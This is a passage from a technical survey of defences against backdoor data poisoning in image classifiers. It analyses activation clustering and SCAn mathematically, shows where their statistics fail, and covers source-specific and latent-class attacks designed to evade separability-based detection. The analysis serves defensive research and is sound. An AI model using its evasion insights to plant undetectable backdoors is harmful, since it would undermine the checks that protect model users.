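Chen and colleagues included the merged digits and the warning signs to test whether 2-means would split a varied class along its natural divisions instead of separating poisoned images from clean ones. They poisoned the merged digits with 6s in one run and with a mixture of 4s, 5s and 6s in another. In all of these tests, the clustering separated at least 99.9% of the images correctly.

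They explain this by what the network has to learn. It must distinguish a 4 from a 7 because those digits have different labels, and a poisoned 4 still looks like a 4, but it never has to distinguish a 7 from an 8 when both have the same label. Their plot of the activations fits this explanation, with the poisoned images near the genuine 4s, 5s and 6s, and the 7s, 8s and 9s much less distinct from one another.

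The test covers only part of the problem, though. Because 2-means splits a class along its largest division, the result shows that the poison formed a larger division than the natural subgroups did. For a class with two equal natural halves and 15% poison, the comparison used earlier for the pets class implies that this happens only if the poison lies more than about 1.4 times as far from the genuine samples as the halves lie from each other. In a clean class, the largest division may well be a natural one.

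The clean version of the merged digits easily passed the retraining test, with 62% of the removed images keeping their label and very few going to any one other class. It also tied for the highest silhouette score among the clean classes. But the images are small and simple, and two mixed classes are a small sample.

### Natural subgroups that a network keeps

Later work shows that networks keep more of the natural differences within a class than the explanation by Chen and colleagues might suggest. After long training, the representations of each class tend to shrink towards their mean, a pattern known as neural collapse. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the ten original classes merged into five. The representations formed five tight clusters, as expected, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes, even though the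 network had never seen those labels. An unsupervised clustering method could reconstruct the original labels from these smaller clusters.

This finding does not contradict Chen and colleagues, who claimed only that natural differences would be smaller than those caused by poison. But it is a problem for the silhouette score, because the score is a ratio of distances and does not change when all the distances shrink by the same factor. Two small subgroups inside a very tight class can score as highly as two large ones that lie far apart. *Intraclass clustering* (2021) uses the silhouette score to measure how distinctly a network's layers separate the natural subclasses under one label.

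Medical researchers use almost the same procedure as activation clustering to look for patients on whom a model performs badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) applied k-means with two to five clusters to late-layer features of X-rays that shared a label. On chest X-rays, this produced clusters with a high proportion of images showing chest drains, the tubes used to treat a collapsed lung. On bone X-rays, the clusters did not separate meaningfully. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) also clusters representations to find unlabelled subclasses and improve a model's performance on them. A defender who treated such a cluster as poison would delete the examples that these researchers want the model to learn from.

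Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) provide evidence from larger networks in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They looked for natural backdoors, which are triggers that work on a model even though nobody poisoned its training data, and found 315 in 56 models downloaded from the internet. One trigger, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture, sent 93.8% of 50,000 ImageNet test images to a single class.

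Tao and colleagues then computed silhouette scores for sets of clean images and for sets that also contained images with natural triggers. The scores overlapped, and many of the clean sets had scores among the highest. A threshold low enough to flag the sets with triggers would therefore have flagged many clean ones.

This experiment is more useful for judging false alarms than missed poison. The training data was not poisoned, and there is little reason to expect the marked images to form a separate group, because a natural trigger works through features that the network already associates with the class. The high scores of the clean sets are more relevant, although ImageNet has only 50 such test images per class, and scores from so few images vary a good deal.

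SCAn, the likelihood-ratio test by Tang and colleagues, gives a milder example. In a collection of face photographs, people with both baby and adult pictures had higher test statistics than other clean classes. SCAn assumes that every class varies in the same way, but most of the other classes did not show people growing up. The statistics were still well below those of poisoned classes, so the defender could use their size to tell the natural subgroups from the poison. That may not work for poison that lies closer to the genuine samples. With source-specific backdoors, Tang and colleagues found no clear gap between the silhouette scores of target classes and clean ones.

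### Why the data alone cannot settle the matter

A better statistic might reduce these false alarms, but perhaps no statistic can remove them entirely. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a trigger is a feature of the data, and that nobody can distinguish a planted feature from a natural one without further assumptions.

In their main example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A network trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on. This is a working backdoor, but every altered image still shows a cat and has the label "cat", and real photos of cats in hats also exist. Other triggers work without any tampering with the training set. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it as a tennis ball,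 and earlier researchers had found that antlers push CIFAR-10 classifiers towards "deer".

If an attacker's hat pictures and an innocent photographer's could produce the same training set, any procedure that uses only the training set must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Statisticians who study contaminated data avoid this problem by assuming that the clean data has a known form, such as a bell curve, but no comparable description of photographs exists.

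Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not, that an attacker can try to violate. Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumption behind activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE as separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples lie apart in the network's representations. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned samples do not help the network to classify clean ones.

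Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define strength by what happens when the number of examples changes. Let g(k) be the average margin by which networks favour the given label on examples with the feature, when exactly k other training examples have it. The strength at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If the eleventh marked example raises the average margin from 0.8 to 1.0, the strength at 10 marked examples is 0.2. The assumption is that, when strength is measured at a chosen fraction of the number of poisoned examples, the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in as many examples as the trigger does.

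The justification is that a backdoor has to work. A network trained on no marked examples should mostly not respond to the trigger, while one trained on all of them should, so g must rise steeply at some point as marked examples are added. If a natural feature with equal support were even stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to worry about the planted one first. This part of the argument is more persuasive as a reason to think the strongest feature is dangerous than as a reason to think an attacker planted it. It replaces the goal of identifying what an attacker planted with that of finding the feature an attacker could best exploit.

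To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks per attack, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and recorded how including each training image affected the output on every other image. They then searched for a group of images that strongly supported one another's labels. In most experiments, they removed the 10% of images with the highest scores.

Across eight attacks, the retrained networks classified between 83.1% and 85.1% of triggered images correctly. Activation clustering had almost no effect on the four attacks with false labels, where accuracy on triggered images remained between 10.8% and 48.9%. The poison made up 1.5% or 5% of the data set, which is about 13% or 33% of the target class if it all carried one label. Both shares are well within the range in which Chen and colleagues had reported almost perfect results. One cannot tell from accuracy after retraining whether the clustering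 failed or the rule for choosing a cluster did.

The new assumption failed in one of the eight settings as first tested. In that setting, 5% of the data was poisoned and each network was trained on half the data. That half contained so many marked images that adding another changed nothing, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The AUROC for picking out the poison was only 0.61, but it rose to 0.99 when each network was trained on 30% of the data. A defender who did not know which images were poisoned would find it harder to notice that the training fraction was wrong.

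Every data set also has a strongest feature, just as every class has a best split into two. The method removes a tenth of the images whether or not anyone has poisoned them, and in these experiments it lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

### A harmful second group with no trigger

The hats are a planted feature that looks natural, but a natural group of images can also be harmful because of the label it carries. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attacker who takes examples of something the model is not supposed to know about and labels them as one of its known classes. An access-control system trained on these examples might learn to accept a kind of person it should refuse. The attacker doesn't need to alter the images or use a trigger, so this is not a backdoor in the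 usual sense.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, one class was treated as unknown, and all its training images were given the label of one of the other nine, the target class. This was repeated for all 90 possible pairs. On average, the networks classified 93.4% of new images from the unknown class as the target class. Their accuracy on the known classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean networks.

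One of the 90 pairs has cats hidden in the dog class. The resulting class contains the same images as the legitimate "pets" class that Tran and colleagues built, and differs only in the name of its label. A test that examines representations has no access to what the label means, so it cannot accept the pets class and still flag the hidden cats.

The rules for judging clusters work poorly here too. The hidden images make up half of the target class, and under the size rule an even split suggests a clean class. If the defender retrains without the hidden cats, the new network has no cat class, so it may well classify most of them as dogs. Under the retraining rule, that would count as evidence that they belong in the dog class.

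Yang and colleagues point out that finding a cluster does not show whether it is a valid subgroup or mislabelled data. Their defence examines the trained network, using 30 clean images of each known class for comparison. It searches for an artificial input that the network classifies confidently even though the input's features inside the network resemble those of no known class. The AUROC was 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on ten classes from a reduced version of ImageNet, while two existing backdoor detectors scored no higher than 0.60 on either. Each figure was calculated using only ten clean networks, so the rate of false alarms is uncertain. The defence also uses images that show what the known classes should contain, which clustering does not have.

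### Examining a suspicious cluster

If clustering finds two groups in a class, a defender can conclude that a single centre and spread describe the class poorly, and can see which samples belong to each group. The defender needs other evidence to decide whether one group is mislabelled, and further evidence to decide whether somebody planted it.

Looking at the samples in a cluster often shows whether their label is right. Chen and colleagues suggest making a mosaic of the images in each cluster, or averaging them into one picture. The mosaic for the suspicious cluster labelled as speed limits showed stop signs with notes stuck to them. For the film reviews labelled negative, they listed the most typical words in each cluster. The larger cluster, with 4,798 reviews, had words such as "bad", "dull" and "never". The smaller one, with 479, had the attacker's signature along with "good" and "funny",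 which are unusual words for negative reviews.

A person who inspected the face photographs the same way would see babies and adults and could leave the class alone. The cats hidden among the dogs would also be obvious, if the person knew whether the class was meant to include cats. Retraining can replace inspection when there are too many clusters to examine, but only if the true class of the suspicious samples is one of the network's classes.

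Cats in hats would pass both checks, since they really are cats. The defender could still measure whether hats change the network's predictions on other images. If they do, that would be reason enough to add pictures of dogs and people in hats to the training set. Someone would have to trace where the original pictures came from to find out whether the hats were an attack.

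## How SCAn tests a class for a mixture

Activation clustering splits every class in two and judges each split on its own. The Statistical Contamination Analyzer, or SCAn, also compares the classes with each other. Tang and colleagues posted it in 2019 and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021. The defender measures how much better two groups fit each class than one group does, and suspects a class if its improvement is far larger than the others'. For this measurement, the defender uses the trusted clean subset to estimate how much clean samples normally vary.

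### A model from face recognition

SCAn treats the representation r of a sample in class t as the sum of two vectors:

r = μ_t + ε_var

All samples in the class share the identity μ_t but differ in the variation ε_var. (The subscript distinguishes it from the poisoning rate ε.) For photographs of faces, μ_t represents the person and ε_var represents the pose, lighting and expression.

Tang and colleagues make two assumptions about these vectors. The first, "two-component decomposition", is that the identity and the variation are independent. The second, "universal variation", is that the variation follows the same distribution in every clean class and among the clean samples of a poisoned class. A poisoned class then has two identities, μ₁ for the clean samples and μ₂ for the poisoned ones, with the same kind of variation around each.

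The second assumption lets the defender whiten a suspect class without knowing which of its samples are clean. If all classes vary alike, the defender can learn the clean covariance from other classes and from the trusted clean subset. Pooling the classes also provides enough data. The traffic-sign network that Tang and colleagues used represents each image with 512 numbers, and a tenth of its training set is about 91 images per class. A covariance matrix computed from 91 such vectors has no inverse, so the defender could not whiten with it. The roughly 3,900 clean images from all 43 classes are enough.

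The model comes from *Bayesian Face Revisited* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2012), which used it to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Its first author is not the Chen who worked on activation clustering. Earlier methods examined only the difference between the two photographs' features, which can discard useful information. *Bayesian Face Revisited* instead models both sets of features together, as correlated if the photographs show the same person and independent if they show different people. The similarity score is the likelihood ratio between these two cases, and it gave 92.4% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs.

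Tang and colleagues extend the model to the representations of any well-trained classifier because they argue that such a network removes most of the noise and strengthens the identity and the variation. They expect the model to hold for traffic signs as well as faces.

### Estimating the two covariances

SCAn subtracts the overall mean and then models both parts, identity and variation, as normal distributions centred on zero. The covariance S_μ describes how the identities of different classes spread, and S_var describes how samples spread around the identity of their own class. The defender cannot observe identity and variation separately, so they estimate the two matrices by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the identity and variation and using those estimates to improve the matrices.

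The defender starts with a guess for both matrices. The expectation step uses them to estimate the identity of each class in the clean subset, then subtracts that identity from each sample to obtain its variation. In the maximisation step, the covariance of the estimated identities becomes the new S_μ, and the covariance of the estimated variations becomes the new S_var. The defender repeats both steps until the matrices converge.

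The printed formula for the identity is long, but it simplifies. For a class with m samples and an average representation r̄, it reduces to

μ_t = m S_μ (m S_μ + S_var)⁻¹ r̄

In one dimension, with S_μ = 4 and S_var = 1, the estimated identity of a class with m samples is 4m/(4m + 1) times the class average. The factor is 0.8 for one sample, 0.976 for ten and 0.998 for a hundred. The estimate is therefore the class average, pulled towards the overall mean when the class has few samples.

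A full EM algorithm would also add the remaining uncertainty about each identity to the covariances. Chen, Cao and colleagues leave this out and call their algorithm "EM-like". The omission makes little difference when each class has many clean samples, but with only a few, the algorithm underestimates the variation.

They also checked whether EM's starting guess matters. Computing the two matrices directly, without EM, gave 87.8% accuracy in matching faces. With EM, accuracy was between 89.3% and 89.4% whether they started from those matrices or from random ones. This is reassuring, but they had 99,773 photographs of 2,995 people, far more classes than most image classifiers have.

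A class with 500 samples of 512 numbers each has a joint covariance matrix with 256,000 rows and columns, which is impractical to invert directly. In a supplement, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2012) show that the inverse consists of only two different blocks, F and G, which a program can compute from matrices with 512 rows. SCAn uses the same formulas. BackdoorBench's independent implementation, *detection_pretrain.scan*, follows the same steps and lets the user choose the network layer and the number of clean samples.

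### Splitting a class in two

The defender then looks for two groups in each class of the full training set, keeping S_var fixed.

1. Assign each sample at random to group 1 or group 2.
2. Estimate the identities of the two groups, μ₁ and μ₂.
3. Compute the direction v = S_var⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂).
4. Project every sample on v and reassign it according to whether vᵀr is above or below t = ½(μ₁ᵀS_var⁻¹μ₁ − μ₂ᵀS_var⁻¹μ₂).

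The defender repeats the last three steps until the groups stop changing. The direction v is a linear discriminant, along which the two means lie farthest apart relative to the spread within the groups.

A short derivation shows what this procedure does. Multiplying out the squares shows that vᵀr is greater than t exactly when

(r − μ₁)ᵀ S_var⁻¹ (r − μ₁) < (r − μ₂)ᵀ S_var⁻¹ (r − μ₂)

Each side is a squared Mahalanobis distance, so each sample joins the group whose mean is nearer after whitening by S_var. This is 2-means on whitened data, except that the means are shrunk slightly towards zero. Like ordinary 2-means, it can converge to a poor split from a bad random start.

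The printed rule appears to have its labels reversed, since it puts samples with vᵀr below t in group 1, although they are nearer to μ₂. If a program followed the rule literally, the two groups would swap labels on every pass. The split would be the same, but the program would never finish if it ran until the labels stopped changing.

SCAn and activation clustering therefore use the same clustering algorithm but measure distance differently. In the invented class from the first section, the genuine samples have a standard deviation of 10 in the first number and 1 in the second, and the poison is six units away in the second. On the raw numbers, 2-means would split the genuine samples in half along the first number, because that removes a variance of about 64, while isolating the poison removes only 3.24. After whitening, the best split isolates the poison.

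The pull on the means has a larger effect when there are few classes. With ten classes, S_μ is the covariance of only ten vectors, so it has no spread in most of the 512 dimensions. Under the printed formula, the estimated identities cannot move in those directions, so the two group means can differ only in the ways that the clean classes differ from one another. Poison that resembles another class would still form a second group, but SCAn would ignore any shift that a trigger caused in a direction where the clean classes do not differ.

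### The statistic J

After the split, the defender compares two descriptions of the class. The first has a single centre, μ_t. The second has the centres μ₁ and μ₂, and each sample belongs entirely to one of them. Since both use the same covariance, twice the logarithm of their likelihood ratio reduces to a difference of squared distances:

J_t = Σ [(r − μ_t)ᵀ S_var⁻¹ (r − μ_t) − (r − μ_j)ᵀ S_var⁻¹ (r − μ_j)]

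The sum runs over all samples in the class, and j is each sample's group. J is therefore how much the total squared distance falls when the defender uses two centres instead of one.

For the values −1, 0, 1, 9, 10 and 11, with a clean standard deviation of 1, the squared distances from the overall mean of 5 add up to 154. The squared distances from the two group means, 0 and 10, add up to 4. J is the difference, 150.

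If the centres are plain averages, the sum has a simple form. Let n be the number of samples, p the share in one group and D the Mahalanobis distance between the group means. Then

J = n p(1 − p) D²

The six values give 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 150, as before. If the split isolates the poison exactly, p is the within-class poisoning rate ε and D is the separation Δ. J is then n times the variance that the poison adds in the mixture formula of the first section, measured after whitening.

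A clean class also has a large J. Suppose its samples follow one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the algorithm splits them at the mean. The upper half averages 0.80 above the mean and the lower half 0.80 below it, so D is 1.60 and J is n × 0.25 × 2.55, or about 0.64n. This is the same 64% of the variance that limits activation clustering. For a class of 1,000 samples, J is about 637.

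The value is so high because the algorithm fits the split to the data. If the defender assigned the samples to two groups at random and left them there, J would follow a chi-squared distribution, whose mean equals its degrees of freedom. In one dimension, J would average 1. Reassigning each sample to the group with the nearer centre raises that average to 637, even though there is still only one population.

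### Why Wilks' theorem does not supply a threshold

Tang and colleagues use a theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938 to decide how large J must be. When a simple model is contained in a larger one, the simple model is true, and there is enough data, twice the log-likelihood ratio approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. A defender could then look up a threshold without running simulations.

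The theorem needs regularity conditions, which *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (Brazzale and Mameli, 2022) reviews. Different parameter values must describe different distributions, and the true value must lie inside the permitted range, not at its edge. A mixture model breaks both conditions when the class is clean. A clean class is a mixture whose second group has a share of zero, the lowest value permitted, and the mean of that empty group can be anything without changing the distribution. A clean class is also a mixture of two groups with equal means, whose shares can be anything.

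*Detecting Mild Traumatic Brain Injury with MEG Scan Data* (2025) gives the same warning about normal mixtures in terms of Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine the parameters. The information matrix for these mixtures can be degenerate, meaning that the data do not determine some combination of parameters even approximately.

Shi and Drton (2024), in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, trace the problem to simulations around 1970, after which researchers proposed a series of corrected chi-squared distributions. Even a correction does not help in one of the simplest cases, testing a standard normal population against a mixture with a second group of the same variance and unknown mean, because the likelihood ratio grows without limit as the sample size n grows, although only as fast as log log n. John Hartigan conjectured this in 1985, and other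 statisticians completed the proof in 2004. The double logarithm is about 1.9 for 1,000 samples and 2.6 for a million, so the growth would be hard to notice in a simulation.

SCAn's statistic, J, departs even further from Wilks' theorem. A proper mixture likelihood allows each sample to have come from either group and weights the groups by their shares. J instead assigns each sample entirely to one group and leaves out the shares. As a result, J grows in proportion to n for a clean class, so in one dimension a chi-squared threshold would flag every class of ordinary size.

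The number of degrees of freedom, k, is also unclear. Tang and colleagues write that it may be in the tens of thousands, but with a fixed covariance the second group adds only one mean vector, which has 512 entries in the traffic-sign network.

### How statisticians calibrate such a test

One remedy is to simulate clean data. SigClust, a test that Liu and others introduced in 2008, checks whether a 2-means split is stronger than a single normal population would produce. *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* (2019) describes the procedure. The analyst splits the data in two and divides the sum of squared distances to the two cluster means by the sum of squared distances to the overall mean, so a low ratio indicates a strong split. The analyst then fits one normal distribution to the data, draws many simulated data sets from it, applies 2-means to each and counts how often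 the ratio is as low as the one observed. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) extends the test to trees of clusters. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) extends it to clusters of very different sizes, which a small amount of poison produces.

J could be calibrated the same way, since it measures the same reduction in squared distance. Each artificial data set would have as many samples as the suspect class and the covariance S_var. The algorithm would split each data set, so the resulting values of J would include the effect of choosing the split.

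Shi and Drton study a remedy that needs no simulation, the split likelihood-ratio test. The analyst divides the data into two parts, fits the mixture to one part, and uses the other to compare the mixture with a single-population model. Because the mixture was not fitted to the second part, a good fit there cannot come from overfitting those samples. If the single-population model is true, the chance that twice the log-likelihood ratio exceeds −2 log α is at most α, for any sample size. A false-alarm rate of one in a million needs a threshold of about 28. Shi and Drton prove that, as the number of samples grows, the test can detect mixtures about as faint as the ordinary likelihood-ratio test can.

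Some modified tests have a known limiting distribution. *Hypothesis test for normal mixture models* (2009) adapts the EM algorithm to test one normal population against a mixture of two, and the resulting statistic has a limiting chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom in the general case.

All these methods control false alarms only if a clean class follows a normal distribution. With thousands of samples, even a harmless departure from normality can lead to a confident rejection, so a correctly calibrated test might flag most clean classes. Comparing each class with the others avoids part of this problem, because a departure that all the classes share raises J in all of them.

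### Comparing the classes with one another

SCAn makes this comparison with the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of a set of numbers from their median. One extreme class barely affects the MAD but could greatly enlarge the standard deviation. When the numbers follow a normal distribution, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation.

Tang and colleagues first standardise J by its supposed chi-squared distribution, as J̄ = (J − k)/√(2k), and then compute

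J* = |J̄ − median(J̄)| / (1.4826 × MAD(J̄))

The defender flags a class if J* exceeds exp(2), or about 7.39.

Substituting the first formula into the second shows that k has no effect as long as it is the same for all classes. Subtracting k from every J moves the median by the same amount, and dividing by √(2k) changes the numerator and the denominator equally. What remains is

J* = |J − median(J)| / (1.4826 × MAD(J))

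Suppose five classes have J values of 600, 620, 640, 660 and 1,710. The median is 640, the distances from it are 40, 20, 0, 20 and 1,070, and the MAD is 20. The last class has a J* of 36, and no other class has more than 1.4. These figures are the same whether k is 512 or 50,000, so the mistaken appeal to Wilks' theorem neither affects nor justifies the final comparison. In practice, SCAn tests whether one class stands out from the rest, and it treats a class as suspicious when its J is more than about 11 MADs from the median.

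Tang and colleagues claim a confidence of more than 1 − 10⁻⁹ for the threshold. That figure would be cautious if J* followed a normal distribution. But the median and the MAD are estimated from only one value per class, and with few classes the MAD can be very small by chance. With three classes, the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring values, so a class passes the threshold when one gap is more than about 11 times the other. If the J values of three clean classes are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, this happens about one time in seven. The claimed confidence is more plausible for a data set with hundreds of classes, provided that the clean values are normally distributed.

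J* carries no information when there are only two classes. The median lies halfway between the two values of J, so both are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. J* is therefore 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, for both classes, however heavily an attacker has poisoned one of them. Tang and colleagues reported J itself in their test on two classes, dogs and fish.

The formula for J* uses an absolute value, so a class with an unusually low J also receives a high J*, although a low J suggests that the class is especially uniform. A defender should therefore check that a class with a high J* has a J above the median. The median represents clean classes only while they outnumber the poisoned ones.

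Class size also affects J, because J as printed is a sum over samples. Clean classes of 500 and 5,000 samples would have J values of about 318 and 3,183. In a data set where most classes have 500 samples, a clean class of 5,000 would stand out because of its size alone. Dividing J by the number of samples would remove most of this effect.

### A worked example

In a one-dimensional example, each class has 1,000 samples and a clean standard deviation of 1. In one class, an attacker has planted samples whose mean is six standard deviations from the clean mean.

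If 5% of this class is poisoned, isolating the 50 poisoned samples gives a J of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 36, or 1,710. Cutting a clean class in half gives only about 637, so the algorithm gets a higher J by isolating the poison. The J values of clean classes would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 30, so the poisoned class has a J* of about 35, nearly five times the threshold.

If 1% of the class is poisoned, separating the ten poisoned samples from the rest gives a J of 356. The algorithm can get a higher J by cutting the class near its middle. The ten distant samples fall in the upper group and pull its mean outward, which raises J from 637 to about 727. That is three standard deviations above a clean class, far below the 7.39 that SCAn requires.

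SCAn would therefore fail to flag the class, and the split would be of little use even to a defender who suspected the class was poisoned. The two groups have about 440 and 560 samples. The smaller group contains all the poison, but about 430 of its samples are clean, so discarding it would remove almost half the class.

Increasing the class to 10,000 samples, with the same 1% of poison, would make the excess in J ten times as large but its chance variation only about three times as large. J* would rise to about 9, enough to flag the class, but the split would still run through the middle of the clean samples.

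### The smallest amount of poison that SCAn can isolate

The algorithm isolates the poison only if this reduces the squared distances more than cutting the clean samples in half does. Dividing both values of J by n gives a rough limit:

ε(1 − ε)Δ² > 0.64

Here Δ is the separation after whitening. The table shows how far apart the groups must be at different poisoning rates.

| Within-class poisoning rate | Smallest separation, in standard deviations |
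|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11.3 |
| 1% | 8.0 |
| 2% | 5.7 |
| 5% | 3.7 |

When ε is small, the required Δ² is roughly 0.64/ε, the same dependence on ε as in Lemma 3.1 for spectral signatures. The requirement depends on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number, so collecting more data with the same share of poison does not help the split.

The constant 0.64 is 2/π, which also appears in the theory of SigClust. *Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023) gives a condition under which SigClust can recognise two groups in low-dimensional data, and the condition requires a function of their separation to exceed 2/π.

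The real limit is likely to be higher, partly because the comparison uses a clean class as the alternative, while poison also raises the J of a cut through the middle, as the worked example showed. At a separation of six standard deviations, the formula puts the limit at 1.8%, but comparing the two kinds of split within the poisoned class puts it at about 2.6%. The groups must also be far enough apart that few samples lie closer to the other group's mean than to their own, which becomes doubtful in the last row of the table.

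Using a single dimension is a more serious simplification, because with more dimensions the algorithm has more directions in which to find a split that happens to suit the samples. For a clean class in d dimensions, a standard bound for normal data puts the average J at no more than about n(0.80 + √(d/n))². With 1,000 samples, this is about 1,010 in 42 dimensions and 2,290 in 512. Chance differences between the group means also add about d to the J for isolating the poison. With 5% poison and a separation of six standard deviations, that J becomes about 1,750 in 42 dimensions and 2,220 in 512. The poison remains easy to see in 42 dimensions, but in 512 a clean class might score as highly as the poisoned one. The relevant d is the number of directions in which the group means can move, which by the printed formulas is less than the number of classes.

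Unequal variation between classes can cause false alarms. If a clean class had twice the usual variance in one direction, cutting it in half along that direction would give a J of about 1,270 instead of 637. Among otherwise identical classes, SCAn would flag it with a J* of about 21. If many classes differ in this way, the MAD grows and prevents most of these false alarms, but poison then needs a higher J to stand out. The limit also depends on S_var being exact, but the defender only has an estimate from the clean subset, and errors in that estimate stretch some directions and shrink others.

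The limit applies once the separation is known, and it doesn't show how far a given trigger will move a given network's representations. If the trigger shifts poisoned samples by 20 standard deviations, poisoning even 0.2% of a class would satisfy the inequality. If the shift is only two standard deviations, about 20% of the class would have to be poisoned, and the two groups would overlap so much that the formula would no longer be reliable.

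## What SCAn found on traffic signs, faces and objects

An attacker can use the data to influence what the network learns, and therefore how far a trigger moves the representations of poisoned samples. Tang and colleagues built a backdoor intended to keep that distance small, then tested SCAn and several earlier defences against it.

### A trigger that works on only one class

The SCAn experiments began with ordinary backdoors on GTSRB, the German traffic-sign collection. The poisoned samples were signs from a single source class with a trigger added, and they made up only 0.5% of the training set. The network still assigned 54.6% of signs carrying the trigger, across all classes, to the target class. It did the same with at least 98.7% of random images that carried the trigger but belonged to no class. The network had evidently learned to recognise the trigger almost independently of the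 rest of the image.

In the source-specific backdoor, which Tang and colleagues call a targeted contamination attack (TaCT), the attacker adds a second set of marked images, called cover images, which come from other classes and keep their correct labels. A network that assigned every marked image to the target class would misclassify the cover images, so it has to use the content of the image as well as the trigger. In the GTSRB tests, at least 96% of marked signs from the source class were classified as the target class, compared with at most 12.1% of marked signs from other classes.

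This brings the poisoned group closer to the genuine one, which explains the overlap in the plot mentioned in the first section.

### How far the groups overlap

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found less overlap when they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with standard data augmentation, such as random flips and shifts. The source-specific poison still formed a visibly separate group. The target class had a silhouette score of 0.29, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary patch trigger and 0.26 for a faint picture blended into the whole image.

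Augmentation may not fully explain the difference between the two plots. Qi and colleagues used t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay together. It can reveal a gap in any direction, while the plot by Tang and colleagues shows only two directions. Differences in the networks and the amounts of poison may also have contributed.

### The networks and the data

Tang and colleagues used four data sets, including ILSVRC2012, the large ImageNet collection of photographs, and MegaFace, which contains photographs of faces, with one class per person.

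| Data set | Content | Classes | Training images | Average images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 | 912 |
| ILSVRC2012 | Objects | 1,001 | 1,281,167 | 1,280 |
| MegaFace | Faces | 647,608 | 4,019,408 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Objects | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

The first experiment covered traffic signs, faces and the large object collection. Four of the networks trained on each dataset had source-specific backdoors, each with a different trigger, and a fifth had none. The target class had a J* (SCAn's measure of how far a class stands out from the others) orders of magnitude higher than those of the clean classes.

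A larger experiment compared SCAn with other defences. It used 1,376 networks trained on GTSRB with ordinary backdoors and as many with source-specific ones, with each of the 43 classes as the target for 32 different triggers. It also used 320 networks of each kind trained on CIFAR-10. For the ordinary backdoors, SCAn had a trusted clean subset of 1,000 test images.

### SCAn and its rivals

Besides activation clustering, the comparison included four defences that do not look for two populations in a class:

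- Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that sends any image to a given class, and suspects a class if its pattern is unusually small.
- ABS looks for a single neuron that responds to a trigger.
- STRIP lays an input over other images and suspects it if the predicted label hardly changes.
- SentiNet cuts out the part of an image that matters most to its label and pastes it onto other images to see whether they get the same label.

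The table gives each defence's false positive rate when it detects 95% of the backdoors. For defences that test classes, this is the share of clean classes they wrongly flag, and for defences that test inputs, it is the share of clean images.

| Defence | What it tests | GTSRB, ordinary | GTSRB, source-specific | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | Classes | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
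| Activation clustering | Classes | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | Classes | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| ABS | Networks | – | – | – | 64.3% |
| SCAn, online variant | Inputs | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.19% | 0.47% |
| SentiNet | Inputs | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| STRIP | Inputs | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |

Every GTSRB network has 42 clean classes, so SCAn's false-alarm rate of 0.15% amounts to about one false alarm for every 16 networks. Clustering wrongly flagged about 33 classes in each network. At a 99% detection rate, SCAn's false-alarm rate stayed at 0.15%, while clustering's rose to 90.6%.

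Tang and colleagues gave some of the competing defenses an advantage. In one test, they let STRIP use only images from the source class, where the trigger works, but its false positive rate on GTSRB was still 54.2%. They also gave SentiNet the exact location of the trigger.

Activation clustering had no such advantage. Tang and colleagues judged its splits by the silhouette score, although Chen and colleagues had found retraining more reliable. Retraining might have produced fewer false alarms, but only if 2-means had separated the poisoned samples from the clean ones. Tang and colleagues report that 2-means became ineffective.

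The false positive rates also depend on thresholds that nobody could have set in advance, because finding them requires knowing which classes are poisoned and adjusting the threshold until the defence catches 95% of them. The table shows that J ranks poisoned classes above almost all clean ones, but it does not test the fixed threshold of 7.39. Detection can be much lower at a threshold fixed in advance. At its recommended threshold, Neural Cleanse caught only 89 of the 1,376 source-specific backdoors on GTSRB.

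On GTSRB, cover images, which carry the mark but keep their correct labels, rarely formed a second group that SCAn could detect. Each network had two classes containing cover images, and the published counts for Neural Cleanse treat these classes as clean. If SCAn had flagged both in every network, its false positive rate would have been 4.8%. Its actual rate was 0.15%, so it flagged at most about 3% of them. This suggests that SCAn mainly detects foreign content in the target class and not the mark alone.

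### The missing test of spectral signatures

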